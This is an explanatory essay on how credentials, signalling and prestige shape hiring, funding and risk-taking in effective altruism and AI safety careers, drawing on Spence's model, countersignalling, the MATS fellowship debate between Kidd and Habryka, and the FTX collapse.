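# Credentials, prestige and risk-taking in effective altruism and AI safety careers

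## Signals, standing and risk: the ideas the debate uses

Effective altruism is a movement that began around 2010. Its members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then try to do it. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The two overlap heavily, since effective altruists paid for much of the early work on AI safety and many AI safety researchers entered the field through the movement.

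Employers and funders in effective altruism and AI safety rely on degrees, fellowships, references and past jobs when they decide whom to back. Some people in these fields think this is a sensible way to choose people for work that is hard to judge. Others think the pursuit of prestige makes talented people conventional and keeps them away from unusual or risky projects that might matter more. Both sides take their main ideas from economics and decision theory.

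### Who hires, who pays and who trains

The AI safety job market is small. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers, estimates that only a few thousand people work on the problem. Some work on safety teams at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work for government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute, or for non-profits like METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that may not be trustworthy. Effective altruism is broader, and includes charities and research groups in global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic prevention.

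Much of the money has long come from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and has funded AI safety since 2015. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away over $4 billion. The much smaller Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly modest grants, many of them to individuals who need several months' pay for a research project or a career change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which a panel of recommenders advises on how to divide the money, most of which comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

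Many people first encounter this market through 80,000 Hours. It publishes career guides and a podcast, gives one-to-one advice, runs a job board and suggests candidates to employers. The organisation says on its *Work with us* page that more than 3,000 people have told it they significantly changed their career plans because of its work.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a research fellowship that pairs fellows with mentors from places like Anthropic, METR and RAND for about three months. It has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS offered a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions data. By MATS's own count,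 three-quarters of the fellows from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

### Why employers need signals at all

A sales manager can see at the end of the quarter who sold what. The results of some charitable work are almost as easy to measure. Coefficient Giving funds efforts against lead poisoning, where doctors can measure the result in blood. After Bangladesh's food regulator acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Coefficient Giving also makes grants to lower the chance of a catastrophe from bioterrorism, but it finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates much less useful for these. A year without an attack doesn't show whether a grant helped. Its staff therefore set intermediate goals, compare grants qualitatively and rank them. Failure also doesn't correct itself as it does in business, where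 an unprofitable firm eventually closes.

Most AI safety work resembles the bioterrorism case. Its aim is to prevent something that may be years away, and if that thing doesn't happen, nobody will know whose work prevented it.

People are hard to judge in advance, too. *MATS fellow selection* compared what fellows had put in their applications with the ratings that their mentors later gave them. The applications accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. (Those figures cover only people whom MATS had already admitted, so applications may do better at sorting the whole pool.)

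A signal is anything observable from which employers and funders infer a quality they can't see, such as ability or commitment. A credential is a signal that an institution issues, such as a degree, a fellowship or a past post. A status marker is any sign that a community esteems someone, such as an invitation to a small private retreat, whether or not an institution issued it. Standing is the reputation and position a person has gained and could lose.

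### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of when an employer has reason to believe a signal. It compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage before knowing what the worker can do, and may not find out for some time afterwards. Applicants can acquire signals, but doing so takes money, time and mental strain. A signal separates able people from others only if these burdens are lighter for able people. If they are the same for everyone, everyone has the same incentive to acquire the signal, and employers learn nothing from it.

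Suppose an able worker is worth 100 to employers and any other worker 60, and employers pay what they believe a worker is worth. An able person who does a demanding fellowship loses the equivalent of 20 in effort and earnings. Anyone else loses 50, because they struggle more to get in and to finish. Employers believe that everyone who completes the fellowship is able and that nobody else is.

| | Able worker | Other worker |
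|---|---|---|
| Pay without the fellowship | 60 | 60 |
| Pay with it | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of acquiring it | 20 | 50 |
| What is left after the cost | 80 | 50 |

An able worker ends up with 80 with the fellowship and 60 without it, so they acquire it. A less able worker would end up with only 50 with the fellowship, so they don't acquire it. Employers then find that every holder is able, which confirms their original belief, and the arrangement lasts. The fellowship paid off for able workers even though nobody in this example learned anything from it.

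If the cost to the others falls to 30, as it might once a language model can write anyone a polished application, they would keep 70 with the fellowship against 60 without it at the old rates of pay. They therefore start acquiring it, and employers who go on paying 100 to every holder lose money. How much the signal weakens depends on the mix of applicants. If at least three-quarters are able, the average applicant is worth 90 or more. Employers can pay that to everyone, the others still cover their cost of 30, and everyone gets the fellowship, so employers learn nothing from it. Spence showed that such an uninformative requirement can be stable, because employers would assume that anyone who skipped it was less able.

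With fewer able applicants, the signal is weaker but still informative. If half are able, the others join in only until they make up a quarter of the holders. Pay for holders then settles at 90, which leaves the others with a net 60, the same as they would have without the fellowship. An employer who sees the fellowship can now be only 75% sure that the holder is able, instead of certain as before.

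Using his own version of these numbers, Spence concluded that making a credential harder need not improve the sorting. Any fellowship that costs the able less than 40 and the others more than 40 separates them perfectly, so making it harder within those limits only adds effort. He also concluded that the sorting can leave nobody better off. If no fellowship existed and half the applicants were able, employers would pay everyone 80. With the fellowship, the able keep 80 after their costs, and the others drop to 60. The able gain from the fellowship only when they are a minority. Spence accepted that his example leaves out the benefit to society of getting the right people into the right jobs.

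Spence's job market differs from those in effective altruism and AI safety in two ways. First, his employers eventually observe what each worker produces and revise their beliefs. Where results stay invisible, employers could mistakenly trust a credential for years. Second, his applicants look for jobs so rarely that they have no reputation for honesty to protect. In a field of a few thousand people with a handful of funders, the same applicants and the people who vouch for them return repeatedly. Employers can therefore use calibrated references, which are recommendations from someone whose past judgements of people they know and trust.

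### Signal, training and network

Besides acting as signals, fellowships and degrees teach people things and introduce them to each other. Two hypothetical cases separate these effects. A fellow who completed MATS but was never allowed to mention it would keep the skills and the friends and lose only the signal. An applicant who won a place and turned it down could still put the offer on a résumé, but would not have gained any skills or contacts from the program.

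All of these can add to a person's career capital, the skills, connections, credentials and savings that widen later options, so the difference may hardly matter to the individual. It matters a good deal to everyone else, because training makes people more capable, while a pure signal just moves one candidate ahead of another. The signal does good only to the extent that it helps the better candidate get the job.

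Alumni of MATS report all of these benefits. In 2024 MATS surveyed fellows from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. When asked how the fellowship had helped them with job applications, 49% cited research or technical skills and 38% cited "legible career capital", roughly the part of a record that a stranger can read off a résumé. Of the respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator. *Where do MATS alumni go?* summarises a later survey of 123 alumni, in which the benefits came in a similar order: 32 respondents credited greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The reference combines two kinds of benefit, since a fellow gets it through the network and uses it as a signal.

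Reading these figures as shares of the programme's value would be a mistake, because people who are doing well are more likely to answer such surveys, and someone who gets a job offer seldom knows whether the skill or the line on the résumé persuaded the employer.

### When it pays to leave a signal out

People with secure standing often seem careless about credentials, and this can be rational. In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) named this behaviour countersignalling and illustrated it with a job interview. Weak, middling and strong workers are worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer, and weak workers are as common as strong ones. Middling and strong workers all have good school grades and must decide whether to mention them. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who praises every strong worker, criticises every weak one, and is equally likely to praise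 or criticise a middling one.

Suppose interviewers assume that anyone who mentions grades is middling. A middling worker who mentions them gets 700. Keeping quiet gives an even chance of 900 or 400, which averages 650, so the middling worker mentions them. A strong worker can count on a good assessment from the boss, and so gets 900 by keeping quiet and only 700 by mentioning grades. Weak workers would have to lie about their grades, and they don't as long as lying costs them at least 300. Only middling workers therefore mention grades, as the interviewers assumed. This holds even if the boss misjudges a quarter of the weak and strong workers, though a strong worker then gains only 12.5 by keeping quiet. Feltovich and colleagues also tested the idea in laboratory games, where high-quality players learned to countersignal when the other side had extra information about them, and almost never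 did so when it had none.

The tactic works only if people already have some other reason to think well of the person using it. A researcher whom every funder already knows can send in a two-paragraph proposal, but a stranger who does the same looks careless. So when eminent people say that credentials don't matter, this may be true for them but not for their audience.

### Kinds of risk

In this debate, a risky project has a wide spread of possible results, including a substantial chance of failure. Personal risk is what the individual stands to lose in income, reputation or prospects if the project fails, while downside risk is the harm the failure may do to other people or to the field. Someone who quits a job to spend a year on an obscure mathematical approach to AI safety takes a large personal risk but hardly any downside risk, since the most likely failure is a paper that nobody uses.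 A respected adviser who persuades a government to pass a bad law may keep both salary and reputation while other people bear the damage.

Many effective altruists hold that they should be far more willing to gamble with the good they do than with their own income. *Risk aversion*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, bases this on diminishing returns. Suppose someone can keep a job paying $100,000 a year or found a company with a 10% chance of paying them $1.5 million a year and a 90% chance of paying $20,000. The company pays more on average, $168,000, but an extra dollar means less to a person the richer they get. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, the gamble is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed $31,000, so it is sensible to keep the job.

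If the same numbers count patients cured, the hundred-thousandth patient gains as much from a cure as the first. An average of 168,000 cures is therefore better than a certain 100,000.

The entry concludes that altruists should be close to risk-neutral, but not fully, because returns diminish somewhat in charity too, as the best opportunities are taken first. How fast they diminish is open to dispute, and several later forum posts address the question, including Philip Trammell's "Against much financial risk tolerance" (2023). A deeper objection is to the argument's assumption that, once diminishing returns are accounted for, nobody should mind risk in how much good they do. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended minding such risk as rational in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Critics reply that others can exploit people who hold this attitude.

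A funder with a large portfolio can also accept odds that would be bleak for one person's career. Someone who spends a career on five successive projects, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success, has a 59% chance of never succeeding. A thousand people who each try one such project can expect about a hundred successes between them.

Downside risk can make a gamble a bad choice even for someone who isn't risk-averse. Suppose the gamble with the patients still fails nine times in ten, but each failure harms 60,000 people instead of curing 20,000. The average falls from 168,000 to 96,000, which is below the safe option, so a risk-neutral altruist would decline. The case for boldness therefore applies to projects whose failures are merely disappointing, and it weakens quickly as failures become harmful.

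Personal risk is different because someone else can sometimes take it on. A grant that pays a normal salary for a year removes most of the financial risk of working on a long shot, without changing the project's odds of success. Savings have the same effect. Reputation is harder to protect because funders can't restore it once it's lost. In some economic models, the better people's reputations are, the stronger the evidence they need before taking a risk.

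## The case for building credentials and selecting strictly

A career lasts about forty years, and most people do their best work well after it begins. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible over a whole career may therefore do better to spend the first few years becoming more capable and better connected, even if they achieve little for others in that time. Richard Ngo, who works in AI safety, makes this case at length in *The career and the community* (2019), an essay for people already committed to effective altruism. He admits that many of his claims lack support and flags the assumptions that matter most.

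### Early work and later work

The main assumption is that people's work in their first few years is generally worth much less than their later work. An organisation has to pay a new graduate and spend a good deal of staff time supervising them. Ngo guessed that a first-time employee takes between six months and two years to become worth having, but called the guess "very uninformed". After several years elsewhere, the same person might be more than ten times as valuable.

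Ngo also assumed that people often gain influence through their career capital as a whole, not mainly through skill. Ngo's example is Jason Matheny, who ran a research agency for the US intelligence services and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Ngo expected a lot from CSET largely because Matheny's team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how American politics works. On this view, people underrate these advantages because it is harder to argue for them than for skill.

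People lose little by acquiring all this outside the movement if skills transfer, as Ngo thought they mostly do. Someone who has led one team can usually lead another. A few years in an outside career also give people information they lacked at the start. It would be hard to tell a student to gamble everything on becoming a senior World Bank executive, but after two years there the student can see whether that goal is realistic.

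Ngo thought social pressure was one reason graduates don't do this more often. The people who hand out money and advice in effective altruism work at its organisations, and younger members admire them. Each organisation also gains by encouraging as many people as possible to apply, because that makes its jobs more selective and so more prestigious. Applicants then forget to ask how much worse the sixth-best candidate would have been than the fifth. So Ngo is also objecting to a kind of prestige that exists only inside the community and draws people away from credentials that would count anywhere.

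Replying to the essay, a staff member at 80,000 Hours agreed that networks and credentials matter as much as skills, but only when they are relevant to the problem. Matheny's were in national security and emerging technology. Years in management consulting would have given Matheny an impressive record but would not have made it possible to found CSET. People who can get a job at McKinsey can also often get one at a top think tank, which carries nearly as much prestige and lets them find out whether policy work suits them. 80,000 Hours had itself once recommended consulting, and its co-founder Benjamin Todd said on its podcast that many readers were still taking that advice from its material.

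Ngo agreed about think tanks but pointed out that they have few openings, so most graduates face a harder choice between general and relevant experience. Which experience is relevant also changes. 80,000 Hours was recommending politics by 2019 but hadn't been a few years earlier, and by 2019 people who might have gone into politics had chosen something else. This is a good reason for the community to spread its members across many careers, but a weaker reason for any one person to pick a career with no obvious connection to the problem they care about.

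A more serious weakness of the tenfold figure is that it compares an experienced person with a new graduate. Someone who had joined an effective altruist organisation straight away would also have improved over those years, and the figure should measure the advantage over that person. Suppose someone spends four years building career capital and does no direct good. If each of their later years is worth ten times one of the direct worker's, the person who built career capital catches up within six months. If it is worth twice as much, catching up takes another four years, and if it is worth a quarter more, another sixteen.

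Sixteen years looks like a long time to people who expect AI to transform society soon. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) asked readers to consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", or how long they are willing to wait for a career to have an impact. In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd noted that Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Todd still doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. The interview sets out three scenarios, ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. In the first, a senior official can do far more than a new graduate. On another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd suggested that people ask when their own impact will peak. Ngo's argument holds up best against this concern when the advantage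 is large and comes quickly. A fellowship of a few months is easy to justify, while starting a five- or six-year PhD now requires more optimism about the time left.

### Who can afford to take risks

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects fourteen replies to the question of how risk-averse talented young people should be about their careers. Most lean towards taking more risk. The clearest exception concerns government. One interviewee tells law students that joining a standard non-profit is the worst thing they could do on graduating, and that they should instead take a mainstream job and build the credibility and connections that will eventually let them change something. The same interviewee sees no reason for caution in people who don't want that sort of influence.

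Academia is another exception. An academic career is already a gamble because most people who start one don't get a permanent post. One interviewee advised against adding to the risk by leaving early, or hinting at it to a supervisor, because it is hard to get back in. *Your goal isn’t really to get a job*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains similar advice about policy work. A questioner suggested that AI is different because Congress will listen to young experts on a new technology. The respondent agreed that young people can succeed in policy, but said they should first earn trust by doing good work.

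Interviewees who give bolder advice often assume that the person taking it has a credential. One recommends spending the years after college on something wild, such as a "really dumb startup idea", and then starting over at a top law or business school, where nobody will mind that it failed. Another says that a decent programmer who went to Harvard and worries about making ends meet is being far too cautious. A third tells people with a top degree and a supportive family not to be scared. In these cases, credentials work as insurance by limiting the harm if a risk goes badly. Another interviewee pointed out that effective altruism loses some people without savings or health cover because they can't take the chance.

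A person could build credentials to put themselves in a position to take risks later, although Ngo conceded that many people keep building credentials and never take the risks. The interviews don't show how often that happens or how often risks pay off, because 80,000 Hours chose interviewees who had impressive careers, which leaves out people whose risks didn't pay off.

### Credentials that outsiders can read

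Credentials are useful in AI safety because the field needs to convince legislators and other scientists, who don't know which researchers insiders respect. Private reputations would be enough if the field only had to convince its own members.

One argument for peer review is that it helps those outsiders judge work they can't check themselves. A minister deciding whether to regulate a technology can't check the mathematics in a safety paper, and can at best find out whether competent people outside the authors' circle have. A journal's reviewers can stop a paper from appearing, so its authors have to answer them. Commenters on a forum have no such power, and a post stays up even if a long dispute about it ends without agreement. Academics in nearly every discipline have settled on some form of peer review, and defenders take this as evidence that it works better than whatever a small community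 might design for itself.

One objection to relying on peer review is that worries about AI would never have got a hearing if everyone had waited for it. Defenders answer that researchers can investigate a claim long before governments act on it. A better objection is that a researcher can get a theorem past reviewers by assuming away the hard part of the problem. Outsiders then trust the result because a journal published it, even though it has little to do with real systems.

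Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how insular the field has become. (Transformer covers AI and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Much AI safety research appears first on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Researchers have to win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Membership is therefore a credential within the field, but government ministers don't recognize it.

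Researchers who don't publish through academic conferences usually cite speed as the reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in AI is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that researchers outside academia tended to give other reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy.

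Insularity has hurt the field's reputation and, to some extent, the quality of its work. Transformer reports frustration among researchers who study language processing with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. These researchers think the newcomers tend to rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Transformer also argues that peer review and long training earn scientists the public's trust, and cites a Pew survey in which most Americans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. The survey doesn't show how much of that trust comes from peer review, which few members of the public ever see. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. The argument is strongest for work meant to persuade outsiders, and much weaker for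 research read only by a few dozen specialists.

### How open growth could spoil selection

Employers and funders also worry that the more a field has to offer, the more people will learn to look as though they belong in it.

Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) prompted a long public argument about this. Kidd, who helps to run MATS, argued mainly that the field gives founders too little status, but also dismissed the fear that rapid growth would dilute the field. Kidd reasoned that if outreach brings in weaker people, funders and programmes like MATS can keep their standards high, forums can adjust their moderation, and funders can slow growth as a last resort.

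Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong and has long experience of judging grant applications, replied that people don't quietly leave when filtering denies them what they think they deserve. Some study the signs the field uses to judge talent and learn to produce them, which makes all those signs less reliable. In the worst case, they organise to try to make the field's judgement worse so that they can get in. He pointed to elite universities, which face constant pressure to lower their admission standards and inflate grades.

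Habryka's *Paranoia* (2025) explains the mechanism with a standard economic model, the market for lemons (defective used cars). Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average, so buyers offer even less. In the extreme case, only lemons are left.

Good researchers may turn down grants if funders can't tell them from imitators. Suppose a year of a good researcher's work is worth 100 to a funder, a year of an imitator's is worth 20, and the funder offers every applicant the average of what their work is worth. Good researchers could earn 70 elsewhere. If four in five applicants are good, the funder offers 84 and the good researchers stay. If half are imitators, the offer falls to 60, the good researchers leave, and the funder is left with imitators, whose work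 is worth 20. No good researcher leaves until imitators make up more than three in eight applicants, so the funder may get little warning.

When real funders grow suspicious, they ask for longer applications and more references rather than cutting everyone's pay. This takes up good applicants' time, and some of them stop applying. In the model, a buyer can avoid the problem by paying for an inspection. Habryka worries about cases where the seller also owns the inspection business. In AI safety, funders mostly rely on referees, fellowships and forum reputations to vet applicants, and a determined applicant can try to influence all of them.

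Other commenters argued against fast growth without assuming bad faith. When a group grows slowly, newcomers have time to absorb what it knows before they teach the next arrivals, but not when too many come at once. (Internet users call this Eternal September, after the month in 1993 when a lasting influx of new users to the discussion network Usenet began.) Reviewing more applications also takes more of skilled people's time, and hurried reviewers miss more of the good ones. On the other side, one field-builder observed that investment banks and trading firms attract many ambitious imitators and still hire well. The same commenter granted that a trading firm soon finds out whether it hired badly, while people hiring in AI safety often don't.

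Habryka's argument is in tension with Ngo's. If everyone followed the advice to build credentials, more applicants would have them for reasons unrelated to ability or commitment, and a selective employer would have to trust credentials less. For Habryka, strict selection means careful judgement by people who understand the work. Habryka wants founders to show their thinking by writing in public, or to spend a substantial period with a mentor who has done so.

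### Have MATS fellows improved or declined?

MATS is the obvious test case for this because it has grown quickly and become a sought-after credential. Kidd said that the bar had risen with every programme for four years, and that rejected applicants had put little pressure on MATS to lower it. The acceptance rate had fallen from one in three in 2022 to about one in 23 by summer 2025, and mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all risen.

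Habryka was astonished, because it seemed "very very obvious" to Habryka that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. It had reached the point where half of them couldn't really explain, at the end of the programme, why AI might threaten human existence. Habryka didn't think Kidd's figures showed otherwise. The acceptance rate would also fall if the programme were attracting more imitators, and mentors' ratings could rise just because MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted good machine learning engineers and then supplied them.

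Kidd agreed with much of this last point. Mentors now care more about carrying out research and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, and Kidd thought this was good. But Kidd said the claim about half the fellows was false, and attributed what Habryka was noticing to a shift from theoretical to experimental work.

One participant who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes thought that quality had slipped slightly. This participant remembered being very impressed by a few people in the fourth and less often by people in the eighth, though the fourth also had more who were "very incompetent". Most fellows in the eighth were very concerned about existential risk, but some seemed never to have thought much about it. This is one person's memory of two cohorts, but it suggests how both sides could be partly right. Selecting on grades, coding scores and research experience would remove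 the weakest applicants, but might also remove some unusual ones whose strengths don't show up in those measures.

Another commenter suggested that the first MATS cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years and had been waiting for a program like it. Once they had attended, later cohorts were bound to contain fewer of them, whether or not imitators applied.

Kidd and Habryka ended the exchange without agreeing, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have changed that, because they want different things from a fellow. The evidence favours Kidd if the field mostly needs people to run experiments. But it may mostly need people who can work out for themselves which experiments matter, and nobody in the exchange had measured that ability. Habryka asked for each mentor's ratings over time, which would at least show whether the same mentors had become happier, but Kidd had no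 such plots ready.

### When a failed project does harm

A commenter on Kidd's post argued that AI safety founders should be risk-averse because a venture capitalist can lose only the money invested, whereas a safety project can do as much harm as good. The commenter also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each launch a harmful project alone, only one has to misjudge it for the project to go ahead. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the project is a good idea, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will launch it.

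Kidd doubted that most new organisations could do much damage, given how much effort companies everywhere already put into making AI more powerful. Kidd's exceptions were a new frontier AI company and a "toxic" advocacy group. However, one person who helped recruit for AI safety from 2018 to 2020 recalled that the work's clearest effect on any participant was to send someone to OpenAI to make its models more capable. Kidd said that around 2% of MATS alumni do such work at frontier companies. A funder who applied the argument for caution to every applicant would probably turn away many harmless ones.

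### What the collapse of FTX supports

People who argue for caution usually cite FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who became one of effective altruism's largest donors. Crary (2023) reports that groups in the movement were directing over $400 million a year at the time. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In *Annotated*, a commentary on Bankman-Fried's version of events, White describes how FTX had lent billions of dollars in customer assets to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, through a backdoor in the exchange's software. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

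Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) urged effective altruism to copy the practices of older philanthropic institutions and become much more risk-averse. Chappell, in *Reflections on Vox’s “How effective altruism let SBF happen”*, thought the movement needed people with more institutional experience, who would often be considerably older, and a clearer division between those who have ideas and those who carry them out. A commenter objected that FTX was never an effective altruist organisation, and that although Alameda was founded mostly by effective altruists, most of them then left, partly because of its poor governance and ethics.

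Screening for credentials would not have stopped Bankman-Fried, who had a physics degree from MIT, had worked at Jane Street, a highly selective trading firm, and had well-known venture capital firms as investors in FTX. Habryka's *Don’t let people buy credit with borrowed funds* (2025) argues that fraudsters often manufacture their own standing. FTX spent heavily on advertising itself as the trustworthy exchange, which brought in more deposits. Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, used investors' money to recruit people with strong reputations, who then vouched for it. Anyone who judged either company by its standing would have trusted it more as the fraud grew.

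The best-known criticism from close to the movement, Carla Zoe Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Vox, January 2023), argues that the movement lacked checks on risk-taking and that institutions, rather than well-meaning individuals, have to provide them. In February 2022, Cremer had taken a list of proposals to William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, but nobody adopted them. They included reporting of conflicts of interest, rewards for whistleblowers and for people who disagree with leaders, less dependence on the movement's own donors, and democratic control over some grants.

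Cremer complains about a lack of expertise. The article describes a community of clever people who had just started work and deferred to its leading figures, partly for fear of looking stupid. As a biology student in 2018, Cremer attended a trial day at Alameda after a senior effective altruist suggested trading cryptocurrency for the cause. Cremer heard there that education could wait. That part of the story supports Ngo's advice to finish one's training first. But several people told Cremer privately that they were afraid to criticise the movement openly, and one believed they had lost funding for doing so. More experienced staff wouldn't have fixed this, because experienced people also need grants.

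The article also criticises strict selection. In 2019 someone leaked Cremer a draft scoring system from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates the movement. The system would have rated conference attendees on qualities such as integrity and IQ, with points for IQ only above 120. It gave low values to people who worked on global poverty or climate change and the highest to those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations. The person who initiated it told Cremer that the Centre had dropped the idea.

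FTX is therefore good evidence for oversight and for putting experienced people in particular jobs, above all in finance and compliance, but not for preferring candidates with impressive records in general. Oversight can also fail. Cremer notes that Enron's executives got round its thorough rules on reporting conflicts of interest. *EA is a global community*, a forum post written after the collapse, takes a middle position. It supports only some of Cremer's proposals, and suggests that effective altruism might need institutions to "credential" its organisations or even its members. Such institutions could make the movement's credentials more valuable by checking conduct before vouching for anyone, though according to the post, any serious attempt to rebuild trust would probably be expensive and painful.

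## The case that prestige steers people away from bold projects

Other effective altruists worry more about good projects that nobody starts than about a second Bankman-Fried. One explanation they give is that people who try something unusual bear the consequences if it fails, while others get most of the benefit if it succeeds. Another is that the community admires some kinds of work more than others, whatever they achieve. It may also be that people who can't tell whether they are reaching a goal start working for the approval of whoever is watching. These explanations call for different remedies. A grant helps a founder who can't pay the rent, but not a researcher who has picked a dull question because a supervisor likes it.

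### Who pays when a project fails

Suppose an AI safety researcher could leave a steady job for two years to test an unusual idea that has a one-in-ten chance of working. The grant would pay $40,000 a year less than the job. Success would lead to better jobs, worth $300,000 to the researcher over a career, while failure would cost the researcher $60,000 in later earnings because employers would wonder what went wrong. Other people would gain $10 million if the idea worked and nothing if it failed. Either way, they would lose the $400,000 of good the researcher would have done in the job.

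| | Effect on the researcher | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the job for two years | −$80,000 | −$400,000 |
| If the idea works (10%) | +$300,000 | +$10 million |
| If it fails (90%) | −$60,000 | 0 |
| Average result | −$104,000 | +$600,000 |

The project would greatly benefit the world in expectation but leave the researcher worse off on average, even before counting any dislike of risk. A perfect altruist would still take it, as would anyone who valued a dollar of benefit to strangers at more than about 17 cents of their own money. The gap between the project's value to the world and its value to the researcher matters because most people care about others somewhat but also have bills to pay.

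A funder who matched the researcher's salary would cut the average loss to $24,000. The rest of the loss comes from the damage failure does to the researcher's reputation. If employers stopped holding honest failures against people, the researcher would gain $30,000 on average. Some professions already treat failure this way. In law, for example, a lawyer who argues a case well gains credit even when the client loses.

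One person in effective altruism wrote that they wanted to start a large project or join an effective altruist organisation, but had to spend a couple of years elsewhere first because outside employers wouldn't recognise that experience.

The movement's growth may have made failure more damaging to founders. When effective altruism was small, everybody knew the few people who were starting projects and respected them just for trying. Senior people now hear from more strangers than they can vet. They hesitate even to give advice, since others might take it for an endorsement, so newcomers have to proceed without it. Most projects also fail too early to reveal much about the founder's ability. A stranger who sees only the failure will rank the founder below an equally talented person who took fewer risks. People who accept this argument tell newcomers to build career capital first, as Ngo did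 for different reasons.

Others in the movement replied that growth had also brought programmes that pay founders while they get started, and donors who expect most of the projects they fund to fail. They hadn't seen many people lose their standing over a failed project. Founders can also start part-time. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, began as a side project. So did 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Both sides relied mainly on personal impressions.

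Even a founder who finds backers can lose money and burn out. One MATS alumnus left a machine learning job in 2024 to build a system for automating safety research, and raised $125,000. More than half went on computing and contractors. The founder spent $5,000 a month of savings during grant rounds that took six months, parted from two co-founders, and stopped in early 2026, burned out. The founder concluded that a small grant can be worse than none, because it keeps a person going without paying for the work. The project had other problems besides funding, as the founder had shown the product to almost nobody, and AI companies had released tools that did much of the same job.

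### Which work earns esteem

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field honours researchers and prolific writers at the expense of people who start organisations or recruit and train others. The complaint is more about esteem than money. Kidd declares an obvious conflict of interest, since Kidd does both, and warns that the essay contains "a lot of hot takes" with less support than Kidd would like.

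The main evidence comes from MATS. Mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate the field would be about six times larger in eight years. Kidd was considering growth of 10 to 100 times in that time, which would require 33% to 78% a year. He concluded that founders and training programmes were the main constraint, because a good one can put many people to work, while an extra researcher adds only one.

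The figures don't fully support that conclusion. A shortage of money or good ideas would also leave many applicants without jobs, and more people may be applying to MATS partly because it pays well and looks good on a résumé. Kidd denied that ideas were scarce and named eight lines of research that could absorb more people. Kidd added that if ideas were scarce, the sensible response would be to make more speculative bets.

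Kidd traces the shortage partly to the academics and individual technical workers who built effective altruism and the rationalist community, a related movement devoted to clear thinking. These communities admire "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, more than the "king power" of assembling and leading a large team of researchers. Researchers also tend to get better pay and easier access to the offices where funders and advisers spend time. The 80,000 Hours podcast features many researchers, and nearly all the founders it invites also do research. Funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, and an influential memo in 2022 argued against building a mass movement. Meanwhile, Kidd noted, the leading AI companies kept growing two- or threefold a year.

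Part of the explanation is temperament rather than prestige. Kidd believes that worry about AI catastrophe attracts sceptical, cautious people who like theory and seldom enjoy pitching to investors or rushing out a first product. If so, greater esteem for founders would mostly help by attracting different people to the field. Technology companies, where founders have much higher status, also compete for those people.

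Esteem also varies within effective altruism as a whole. A forum user, freedomandutility (2023), in *Don't optimise for social status within the EA community*, listed four ways in which it departs from expected impact:

- Jobs at effective altruist organisations carry more status than jobs elsewhere, which the writer considered the most serious mismatch.
- Work on the long-term future carries more than work on present problems.
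- Research carries more than operations, except at the very top of an organisation.
- Philosophy carries more than technical research.

Kerry Vaughan, who then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had made a similar list in 2018 of what people needed to be "cool": knowing the current consensus, working on whatever had recently become fashionable, and having philosophical or technical skills. Vaughan thought this pushed people to reshape themselves for AI safety, cultured meat or biosecurity when they would have done more good at something else, as it had earlier pushed them towards high-paid jobs so they could donate. The Centre had tried to correct the bias by running a retreat for people interested in operations and working with 80,000 Hours to promote operations jobs.

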